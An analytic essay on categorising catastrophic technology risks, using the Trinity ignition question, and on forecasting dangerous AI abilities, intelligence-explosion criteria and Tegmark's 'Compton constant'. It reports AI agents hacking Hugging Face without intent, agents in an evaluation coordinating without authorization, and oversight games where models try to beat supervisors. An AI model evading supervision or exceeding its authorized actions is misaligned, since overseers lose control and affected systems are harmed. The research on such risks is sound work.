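The most common categories today come from work on AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that most analysts divided the risks into misuse and accident. Misuse means that people use a technology unethically. The clearest cases are malicious, such as faking a video to cause political disruption. An accident is harm caused by an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

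Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk. A technology can do harm by changing people's incentives and circumstances, and existing incentives can push people to use a technology dangerously. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, which ran as intended and which nobody misused. The timetables interlocked so closely that a country had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent view this helped to cause the war and widen it.

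One way to recognize a structural risk is to imagine that one person had behaved differently. Denying a criminal access to a technology can prevent misuse, and a more careful engineer can prevent an accident. If the danger would have stayed about the same whatever any one person did, it is structural.

Two later schemes divide the ground differently. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach and split accidents in two, according to whether the AI knows that it is acting against its developer's intent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, use three categories. The schemes correspond roughly as follows:

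| Source of harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person uses AI to do harm | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| An AI knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction |
| An AI does harm without knowing it | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction |
| Incentives and interactions among many actors | Structural risk | Structural risk | Systemic risk, in part |

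The match in the last row is loose, because Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that come from using very capable AI widely across society, such as job losses. A race between two developers could do harm before either had released anything, so the risk would be structural but not systemic. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed before safety separately, as an obstacle to managing risk.

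Misalignment does not apply to a bomb, which has no knowledge or goals. Misuse doesn't fit either, because nobody wanted to ignite the atmosphere. That leaves accident, structural risk, or a class that these schemes omit. Shah and colleagues allow for the last possibility, saying that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything.

### The case for calling it an accident

Zwetsloot and Dafoe define an accident as an AI system behaving in a way its makers did not intend. If we extend that definition to any technology, igniting the atmosphere would have been an accident, because the physicists did not intend it.

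Ignition would not have been a malfunction, because the bomb would have worked exactly as designed, with no broken part or operator error, but it could still have been an accident. That depends on whether the system at Trinity includes the air around the bomb. If it does, ignition would have been unintended behaviour, as when a self-driving car with working brakes and cameras hits someone because its designers misjudged the road. Shah and colleagues' category of mistakes comes close to this, since they trace mistakes to the complexity of the real world. In their example, an AI that runs a power grid burns out a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance, whereas at Trinity the physicists would have been the ones who did not know.

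The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, summarized in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, describes accidents in which nobody does anything seriously wrong. They happen in systems with two properties. The parts interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine as no designer expected, and they are tightly coupled, so one failure quickly causes others and leaves no time to intervene. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, four failures coincided. The operators could easily have handled each one separately, but together the failures produced misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made things worse, and over half of the reactor core melted. Perrow concluded that such accidents are rare but inevitable, and that people should abandon or drastically redesign some systems instead of just trying harder to run them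 safely.

Atmospheric ignition would have been an extreme case of tight coupling, since nobody could have stopped it. But it would not have needed a complex interaction of failures. The only failed component would have been a calculation that wrongly ruled ignition out. In Perrow's scheme this resembles the collapse of a dam, where one part fails and the rest follows. He calls this a component failure and considers it preventable.

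The danger would also have accumulated differently. If a plant has a chance $q$ of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in $n$ years of operation is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With $q$ at one in a thousand, a hundred plants running for ten years have a 63 per cent chance of at least one accident. Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere depended on a fixed fact about air, so identical bombs in identical air would have ignited it every time or never. Someone who put the chance that ignition was possible at one in a thousand should therefore have put the total risk of a thousand identical tests at one in a thousand too, all of it in the first test.

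Ignition is hard to handle as engineers handle other accidents, because the Trinity test was itself the dangerous act. Shah and colleagues expect standard practices such as testing to prevent most severe mistakes, so they leave mistakes outside the scope of their paper. They also recommend introducing a technology in stages. The bomb project did hold a rehearsal on 7 May 1945, exploding about 100 tons of TNT near the test site, but chemical explosives reach only a few thousand degrees, so the rehearsal provided no evidence about fusion.

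Ignition would still have been an accident, even with no possibility of a second trial, just as a plane crash that kills everyone on board is an accident. The difference is that nobody could have used the disaster to prevent another one.

Some people object to the word "accident" because it seems to excuse those responsible. One commenter on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it to mean that a disaster can be negligent without being intended, and would then fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" suggests more strongly that nobody in particular was at fault. Likewise, ignition at Trinity would have been an accident whether the physicists had studied the danger and honestly got it wrong,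 or a physicist had thought there was a 10 per cent chance of ignition and gone ahead anyway, as Ellsberg believed of Fermi. The physicists in the first case would deserve much less blame.

### The case for calling it structural

Ignition counts as a structural risk only if no single person could have made much difference, and some evidence suggests that no one could. The bomb project carried on after Germany surrendered. American leaders also wanted a result in time for the Potsdam conference with Stalin, which opened the day after the test. If Oppenheimer had resigned over ignition, someone else would probably have run the test. Secrecy also kept independent physicists from checking the calculation.

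Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a disaster that looked like an accident until investigators examined the incentives. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

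The Uber case differs from Trinity in an important way, because the Uber engineers gave up a safeguard that would have worked, whereas the Trinity scientists could have overlooked a reaction in the air even in a perfectly coordinated world with no enemy and no deadline. Haste and secrecy make such an oversight more likely, but removing them does not guarantee that anyone will discover the reaction.

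Ignition also fails Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own test if the evidence was conclusive. Had Bethe proved in 1942 that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, one person's work would have stopped the project. The proof would also have stopped the Germans if they had learned of it, because no government gains by igniting the atmosphere. Rivalry becomes dangerous when doubt remains, since each side may then accept a small chance of disaster for fear that the other will.

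Bostrom sees the same danger in AI. In a note to his discussion of the wartime bomb, he says a race to build a superintelligent machine could force the leading developer to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. He classes this as Type-2a, the type driven by powerful actors' incentives.

His classification assumes that the leading developer recognizes the danger. If every developer wrongly believed its AI to be safe and would have launched it even without a rival, the same machine could cause the same disaster, but it would be a Type-0 case, the kind that comes from a hidden risk. To show that a race caused the disaster, one would therefore need to know what the developers believed and what they would have done without competitors, as well as that a race existed.

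*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse. Limiting the category to risks where structural causes are especially important would leave its boundaries vague. It seems better to treat structure as a cause that can contribute to any disaster. On this view, atmospheric ignition could have been an accident that wartime pressure made more likely.

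### The case for a class of its own

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no sound basis for calculating any. People now also speak of unknown unknowns, the possibilities that nobody has thought to ask about. The bomb project faced all three:

- Engineers could fire detonators again and again and count the failures, which gave them a risk in Knight's sense.
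- Whether air could burn was uncertain, because nobody had a record of atmospheres that had or had not ignited.
- Smoke from burning cities might cool the whole planet, but scientists did not propose this until the 1980s, so in 1945 it was an unknown unknown.

The argument for a separate class begins with the fact that the danger depended on whether air can sustain fusion, a matter of physics that neither better engineering nor better politics could change. If air could sustain fusion, nobody would have survived the test that revealed it. People could therefore protect themselves only by finding out before the first test or by never holding one.

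The sociologist John Downer's category of "epistemic accident" comes close to this. It covers failures that happen because a well-founded belief turns out to be false. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Downer argues that engineers have to act on beliefs about how materials behave, and that even well-founded beliefs can be false. He therefore rejects the assumption that every technological failure implies an error and was in principle foreseeable.

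Hindsight can make such accidents look like negligence. *Accidents, Normal* describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that released toxic gas shortly after government inspectors declared it very safe. The inspectors came back, called the plant "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. They may have missed real negligence the first time, but the second time they also knew things that nobody had known before the release.

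Bostrom's imagined history in which Trinity ignites the air fits Downer's idea well. But Downer calls his category a kind of accident, and investigators could examine the damaged plane after the airline disaster. If ignition deserves a class of its own, it must be because no one would be left to investigate it.

A sceptic can answer that the class merely reflects ignorance and disappears once people know whether a bomb can ignite the air. If it cannot, there is no risk left to classify. If it can, anyone who explodes one is either trying to cause a catastrophe or gambling under pressure, which misuse and structural risk already cover. Every catastrophe from an unfamiliar technology would therefore belong to the class only until people learned that the technology could cause it.

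This is a good objection to treating hidden facts as a permanent category, but the category is still useful. People have to decide about a first trial while the fact is unknown, so they need to recognize that situation when they are in it. Doctors similarly order tests for an unexplained fever, even though they know it is not a disease. The category describes what people know, while accident and structural risk describe what causes the harm, so it is not an alternative to them, and Trinity could have involved all three.

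### Chemicals, smoke and mirror bacteria

A risk can change category, as the risk from ozone-destroying chemicals did. At first the danger lay in a fact nobody knew, that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer. Once chemists discovered this, the remaining problem was structural, because each country that kept making the chemicals gained from them while the whole world bore the damage. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol as a case in which countries managed to cooperate against a technology's unintended effects.

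Scientists already knew about the danger in 1985, when British researchers reported a deep hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but they had not predicted the hole because their models left out reactions on the surface of polar cloud particles. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for research on ozone, later pointed out that industry might have used compounds of bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently, so the world could have faced a catastrophic global loss of ozone in the 1970s, before anyone was prepared. Bostrom imagines a variant in which industry needed far more chlorofluorocarbons, which are also powerful greenhouse gases. If their effect on the climate had been large and delayed, they could have caused a climatic disaster.

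In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and make harvests fail around the world. Researchers raised the possibility in 1982 and 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union already had tens of thousands of warheads. Bostrom notes that war planners had largely ignored it. A nuclear war before 1982 would have belonged to several categories. Governments would have burned cities deliberately, out of fear of each other, and people in neutral countries would have starved from an effect no one had foreseen.

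Knowing about nuclear winter has not removed the danger, because a government that gives up its nuclear weapons to prevent one may leave itself open to attack. Proof that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere would have removed the danger of ignition, since a government could avoid it by never exploding a bomb and no rival could gain by exploding one. Bostrom points out that both superpowers accepted that the threat of annihilation was real, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. Scientists still dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be, but even a precise answer would not end the rivalry between nuclear powers.

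Mirror-image bacteria fit the hidden-fact class best. Many biological molecules occur in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might escape immune systems and natural predators that recognize the usual ones. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror life, warned in the journal *Science* that it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create it unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

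Researchers began studying the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had made one, and they can continue without wartime pressure by studying mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce. However, a malicious person could learn from the warning what to build, and laboratories elsewhere could ignore it. If someone later releases a mirror bacterium, the cause will probably be misuse or a failure to agree on a ban, because the danger is no longer hidden.

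### Who must act, when and on what evidence

The categories lead to different advice:

| Main source of the danger | Who must act | When | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended behaviour | Builders and operators | During design, testing and use | Test results and records of past failures |
| Pressure from rivals | Governments or developers together | Before stopping becomes too costly | Knowledge of each other's plans and ways to verify promises |
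| An unknown fact of nature | Independent scientists, and someone able to delay the trial | Before the first full trial | Theory, measurements of parts of the process and natural precedents |

For Trinity, treating the danger as an unknown fact would have meant measuring how readily nitrogen fuses before testing the bomb. Judging by the nine months that the Oak Ridge cyclotron took to build, the delay might have been a year or more. Let $p$ be the probability that the bomb will ignite the air, $E$ the number of people this would kill, and $C$ the number of lives the delay would cost. If $d$ is the chance that the measurement reveals a real danger and that everyone then stops, waiting saves lives on average when

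$$p\,d\,E > C$$

If the delay would have caused a million deaths, ignition put 2.3 billion lives at risk, and the measurement was certain to succeed, waiting was worthwhile for any $p$ above roughly one in 2,300. At Compton's limit of three in a million, waiting would not have been worthwhile unless future generations also counted.

Under this formula, wartime pressure makes inquiry less worthwhile, even though it does not affect whether the air can burn. An ongoing war raises $C$, and a rival who would ignore a warning lowers $d$. Bostrom makes the related point that assessing a risk reduces it only if someone then takes another countermeasure. A measurement at Trinity would have protected nobody unless the people in charge were willing to cancel the test.

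Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments that regulate AI. If they act early, they may adopt rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime. Waiting has some value with ordinary accidents, because people can learn from small failures what needs fixing, but it had none with atmospheric ignition, because the first conclusive evidence of danger would have been the disaster itself.

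Shah and colleagues hope to avoid that situation with AI. They assume that AI's general abilities will grow without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, so that each system gives some warning about the next. They acknowledge that if developers went straight from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. The first trial of a powerful AI could therefore resemble Trinity more or less closely, depending partly on how far the AI goes beyond systems already tested.

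## Whether dangerous AI capabilities can be calculated before they appear

Before developers build an AI system more capable than the ones they have tested, they can predict some of its properties quite accurately, but not the abilities that worry people most, such as breaking into protected computer networks or doing AI research.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a list of the reactions that release energy, an upper bound on the energy gained, and a known way for hot air to lose heat when they studied whether the atmosphere could ignite.

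Nobody has a list of the abilities that training could give an AI model. Physics sets an upper bound on what any computer can do, but that bound is probably too far above present systems to rule out anything of interest. A model also does not lose abilities the way hot air loses heat. The closest parallel is in models of AI research, where improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out.

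### What the average error leaves out

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, over and over, and its training error (usually called the loss) measures how badly it does this on average. Developers can predict this number well. The usual formula, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives it, is

$$L(N, D) = e + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the amount of training text. Developers fit the other quantities to the results of smaller training runs. The constant $e$ is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became. If $\alpha$ is about a third, making the model ten times larger roughly halves the second term. Relationships like this are called scaling laws. OpenAI used the method to predict certain properties of its model GPT-4 from models that had needed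 less than a thousandth of the computing power.

But $L$ is an average over all the text. Passages where the next word depends on spotting a security flaw in a program are so rare that a model could go from hopeless to expert on them while $L$ barely changed. All the danger from an AI model may come from one such rare ability, which an average can hide. Averages were enough for LA-602 because no single collision between nuclei could endanger anyone and only the total heat mattered.

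### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 a group led by Jason Wei, then at Google, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. A year later Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that much of the sudden improvement came from the scoring, because many of the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers.

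If a task takes 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time will finish about one attempt in 800. With 90 per cent accuracy per step it will finish 4 per cent of attempts, and with 98 per cent accuracy it will finish 55 per cent. Someone who counts only finished tasks will therefore see almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even though accuracy per step improves steadily.

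The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since run a test that shows both effects. The test simulated a 32-step attack on a small company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. The later Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. The average number of steps completed rose by a little over a third, while the success rate went from zero to 30%.

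Schaeffer's group was probably right that the scoring produced many of the leaps. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the owner of a network cares whether an attack succeeds, not how many of its steps a model can complete. Counting steps gives useful warning only if someone has already thought of the danger, divided it into steps and worked out how many a model must complete to be close to success.

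### Forecasts that newer models overtook

Later research has improved the forecasts without making them reliable. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), a model's accuracy on a task often follows a simple curve as computing power grows, if developers keep everything else the same. In practice, developers train models in different ways and the scores are noisy, so the curve often fails. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* uses a neural network that learns to extrapolate instead of a fixed formula, but still calls reliable prediction of particular abilities "a challenge".

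*Prescriptive Scaling* also uses an approach closer to that of LA-602. It estimates the best performance, rather than the average, that developers can get from a given amount of computing power. An upper limit is the right thing to look for when assessing safety, but this one is fitted near the top of the results from existing models, so a new training method could produce a model that exceeds it. The limit in LA-602 came from the size of the nitrogen nucleus, which no later invention could change.

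AISI's own forecasts have changed quickly. The institute measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI models can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the estimate for 80 per cent reliability had fallen to 4.7 months, and that newer models then did better than even this faster trend predicted. The revision roughly doubled the growth expected over a year, from a factor of 2.8 to nearly 6.

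### A criterion for runaway research

The best candidate for an ignition criterion comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI could speed up its own development. They imagine AI systems that can do all the work of AI research. With the number and quality of computer chips held fixed, progress can come only from software, which for them includes algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the software further, much as fusion in air would have had to sustain itself.

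They explain the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Progress then keeps accelerating and, in the example, becomes infinite after eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

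Outside the example, Eth and Davidson describe the balance with a single number, $r$, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If $A$ is the level of the software and $W$ is the total research, then $A$ grows as $W^r$. Once AI systems do the research, the amount they do each month is proportional to $A$. Combining the two gives the growth rate of the software:

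$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\,1 - 1/r}$$

If $r$ is above 1, the exponent is positive, and better software means faster growth. If $r$ is below 1, growth slows as the software improves. Each doubling takes $2^{1/r - 1}$ times as long as the one before. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling takes a month, compared with about six months for language models when they wrote, which gives these results:

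| Value of $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | Three doublings in 7 months, the fourth after 15 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | Five doublings in 10 months |
| 1 | The same | One doubling every month |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | Unlimited within 5.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | Unlimited within 3.4 months |

"Unlimited" cannot be literally true, because $r$ must fall towards zero as software approaches the best the chips allow. But Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be only slightly above the first systems able to do AI research. They argue that humans are just the first animals on earth clever enough to do science, and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible.

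A value of 1 separates growth from decline here, as it does for LA-602's safety factor, but a value on the safe side is much less reassuring for software. This is because air with a safety factor above 1 cools, while software with an $r$ of 0.7 keeps improving and loses none of its gains. The software would still become about thirty times better in ten months, which Eth and Davidson compare very roughly to the yearly progress of the leading AI systems when they wrote. It would also start from systems that could already replace AI researchers.

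### What the estimates are worth

Unlike most dangerous abilities, $r$ can be estimated before the event, because human research obeys the same relationship. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the growth of efficiency in several fields with the growth in the number of researchers:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning and optimization | 1.1 |
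| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Early figures from Epoch suggested that $r$ was at least as high for language models as for image recognition. Later estimates fall on both sides of 1. The measurements are also crude. Counting researchers does not account for their skill or access to computing power, and measuring how efficiently models reach an old score leaves out their new abilities.

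Eth and Davidson raised their estimate to a best guess of 1 to 4 to allow for these new abilities and for methods that improve a model after its main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical figures come from years in which computing power was growing and their scenario holds it fixed. Progress slows from the start at the bottom of this range and runs away in a little over three months at the top. Most of these adjustments are judgements, so the range is not a measurement with error bars.

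Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made worst-case assumptions and still found that the air would cool. Worst-case assumptions about AI research give an $r$ of 2 or more, and therefore an intelligence explosion. Such assumptions can settle a question only when even the worst case is safe, so the result for AI research depends on the true value of $r$, which nobody knows.

### Chips, experiments and training time

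The strongest objection to a runaway is that experiments take computing power. AI researchers find better algorithms largely by trying them out, so a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. Some past advances may also have been easy to find only because larger computers had just made them possible, and with fixed chips those easy discoveries would stop.

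A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose that research each month grows only as $A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ below 1 because the researchers compete for chips. Progress then accelerates only if

$$r\,\gamma > 1$$

With the central estimate for image recognition, 1.4, $\gamma$ has to be above 0.71. Doubling the number of AI researchers would have to raise their combined output by at least 64 per cent. That seems plausible for work that consists mostly of thinking, and much less so for work that consists mostly of running large experiments. (If an estimate of $r$ already allows for the shortage of chips, as the range of 0.5 to 2 does, including $\gamma$ as well would count it twice.)

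Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, stop the unpromising ones early and work on improvements that need little computing power, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate to large ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. As AI training becomes more predictable, it gets easier to forecast what a large model will do, but a runaway would also need fewer large experiments.

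The most capable models have also taken months to train, and if every generation takes that long, software cannot double every few days. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. After a thirtyfold gain, developers could train a model in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective computing power as before. If each training run is shorter than the last by a constant factor, even infinitely many runs take a finite time. Eth and Davidson conclude that training would probably delay a runaway rather than prevent it, although they admit that this question and the one about experiments are both open. They also assume that efficiency keeps rising fast enough to shorten the runs, which is part of what their argument is supposed to show.

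Even an exact value of $r$ would say only how fast software improves. It would not reveal which abilities the better software will have.

### Abilities found by testing in 2026

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, with help from a security company and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Earlier simulations contained a weak path for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this one had no planted way in, so its builders could not have listed the steps of a successful attack beforehand.

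OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its simulations before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

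The result overstates what an ordinary user could do, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. But these conditions don't explain why the people who built the test misjudged how long it would last. They had better information about AI hacking than almost anyone, and Claude Mythos Preview had first completed their much easier network only that April.

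The companies' discoveries in cryptography were even harder to foresee. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

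These weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Somebody would have had to know about a weakness already to calculate that a model would find it. The same problem arises with any ability to discover things. What a model can discover depends on what the world contains as well as on the model, so even a perfect theory of AI training would fail to predict some discoveries.

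Cryptographers had relied on an argument from precedent, much as physicists did with cosmic rays. Anthropic and OpenAI state it as the principle that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Its weakness is that all the earlier attempts had come from less capable attackers. The two companies are sensibly keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret, but this means outsiders can't judge whether there were warning signs in earlier models.

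### Thresholds, staged tests and safety cases

When developers cannot calculate what a model will be able to do, they test it in stages and decide beforehand which results will require stronger precautions. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. The rating also applies if the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

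OpenAI's early tests of GPT-6 Astra did not prove that the model had reached this level, but the company reported that it could not rule this out and began strengthening its security on that basis. This approach rightly puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is harmless. Astra later became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and the company says it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it tested the protections. The protections also applied inside the company. OpenAI lists stricter isolation, encryption of the stored model, monitoring of everything the model did, and an evaluation that Astra had to pass before employees could use it.

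Precautions inside the company matter because testing can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). METR, which independently evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had acted together in ways nobody had authorized.

Eth and Davidson propose a similar threshold for AI research. Companies would promise not to build systems that speed up software progress beyond, for example, five times its recent pace unless they had strong security, ways to keep a misaligned AI from corrupting its successors, and outside oversight. To anticipate when they might reach the threshold, companies would measure how fast software was improving and how much AI tools were raising their employees' productivity.

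Every such threshold needs a margin, because abilities grow between one test and the next. If ability doubles every $d$ months and a developer tests every six months, it grows in between by a factor of

$$2^{6/d}$$

The factor is 1.7 using AISI's estimate of November 2025, when $d$ was 8, and 2.4 using its estimate of February 2026. A developer who had set the margin by the earlier figure could have crossed the threshold between two tests without noticing. Testing in stages therefore still requires the forecasts it was supposed to make unnecessary, because developers need one to choose how far apart the stages should be.

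A safety case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have long had to produce them, and LA-602 was in effect a safety case for the atmosphere, although it came after the test. The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. OpenAI can no longer argue this about Astra and hacking, so its case depends on the safeguards working. This is a weaker argument than the one about the atmosphere, because nobody can make the air burn, whereas a safeguard has to hold against every user who tries to get round it and against the model itself.

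Tests also tend to show only the least a model can do with the tools, time and computing power that the testers allowed, whereas a safety argument requires an upper limit. AISI's doubling times, for instance, apply to models limited to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per task, but AISI let some models use up to 100 million in its 32-step simulation. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single new technique, applied after training, often improved a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase. A model may therefore become considerably more capable after it passes its tests, even if nobody retrains it.

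### No single first test

The finding that air has no ignition point also applied to bombs that nobody had yet designed. But showing that one AI model cannot do something does not prove that the next one can't do it either. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy were evidence about that model, but they would have badly misled anyone who used them to predict what its successor could do.

AI development also has no single decisive moment like the Trinity test on 16 July 1945. A model's abilities can first matter during training, in a test, when employees start to use it, after its release or when somebody connects it to new tools, and several companies are going through these stages at once. One calculation therefore could not precede all of these stages, nor could one official cancel them.

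One large advantage of having no first test is that developers could learn from the Hugging Face break-in and the results on Zero Energy, as no one could have from a burning atmosphere. OpenAI says it changed its safeguards after the break-in. How much warning such events give depends on the gap between models. The value of $r$ matters most here, because if it is well above 1 when AI systems take over AI research, that gap could shrink from months to days, leaving people no time to test one model before the next replaced it.

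## Proposals to put a number on losing control of AI

Developers cannot yet calculate which dangerous abilities a new AI model will have, so they have no established way to calculate the chance of losing control of it. In May 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark, who had estimated the risk from particle accelerators with Bostrom in 2005, called on companies to calculate that chance as a percentage before they release a superintelligent system, meaning one that surpasses humans in every kind of thinking. He said it was "not enough to say 'we feel good about it'", according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025).

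Tegmark uses the term "Compton constant" for the probability that humans lose control of such a system, and he said his own calculation had put it at 90 per cent. He hoped that a figure agreed by several companies would create the "political will" for international safety rules.

### Where the 90 per cent comes from

The figure apparently rests on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark wrote with three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They studied a plan for controlling very capable AI in stages. People use a weak AI they trust to supervise a stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger one supervises the next, and so on.

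The researchers had language models play four games, in which one model supervised and another tried to get past it. They rated the players as chess players are rated. If the supervisor has a rating of $E_G$ in the game and its opponent has $E_H$, the supervisor wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

An opponent 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven. Adding a stage makes each gap smaller, but every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. In an evenly balanced game, one stage of 400 points succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 24 per cent of the time, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time. Extra stages help when the game favours the supervisor. If a supervisor beats an opponent of equal general ability ten times out of eleven, splitting the same 400-point gap into two stages raises the chance of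 success from 50 to 58 per cent.

For an AI 400 points above the first supervisor in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates with the best number of stages:

| Game | Supervision succeeds | Supervision fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia, a party game with secret roles | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Inspecting computer code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| A role-played crisis at an AI company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

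Tegmark's 90 per cent matches the failure rate in the last two games. An estimate based on the debate game would have been about 48 per cent, although a judge who guessed at random would have failed only slightly more often. Failure rates would generally have been higher with a larger gap in ability, and nobody knows how large the gap to a real superintelligence would be.

The 90 per cent figure also assumes that the AI tries to escape supervision, because the researchers instructed the models to do so. If a real system had an even chance of trying, the same results would imply a 45 per cent chance of losing control. Other safeguards could lower that further. The figure also describes a plan that may not be in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading company using this kind of staged supervision in production.

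Engels and colleagues call their games simplified and say that the method would yield an estimate of the Compton constant once researchers apply it in more realistic settings. The headline figure of 90 per cent summarises the results of two games reasonably well, but it is a very weak estimate of what would happen with a real superintelligence.

### A precedent without a calculation

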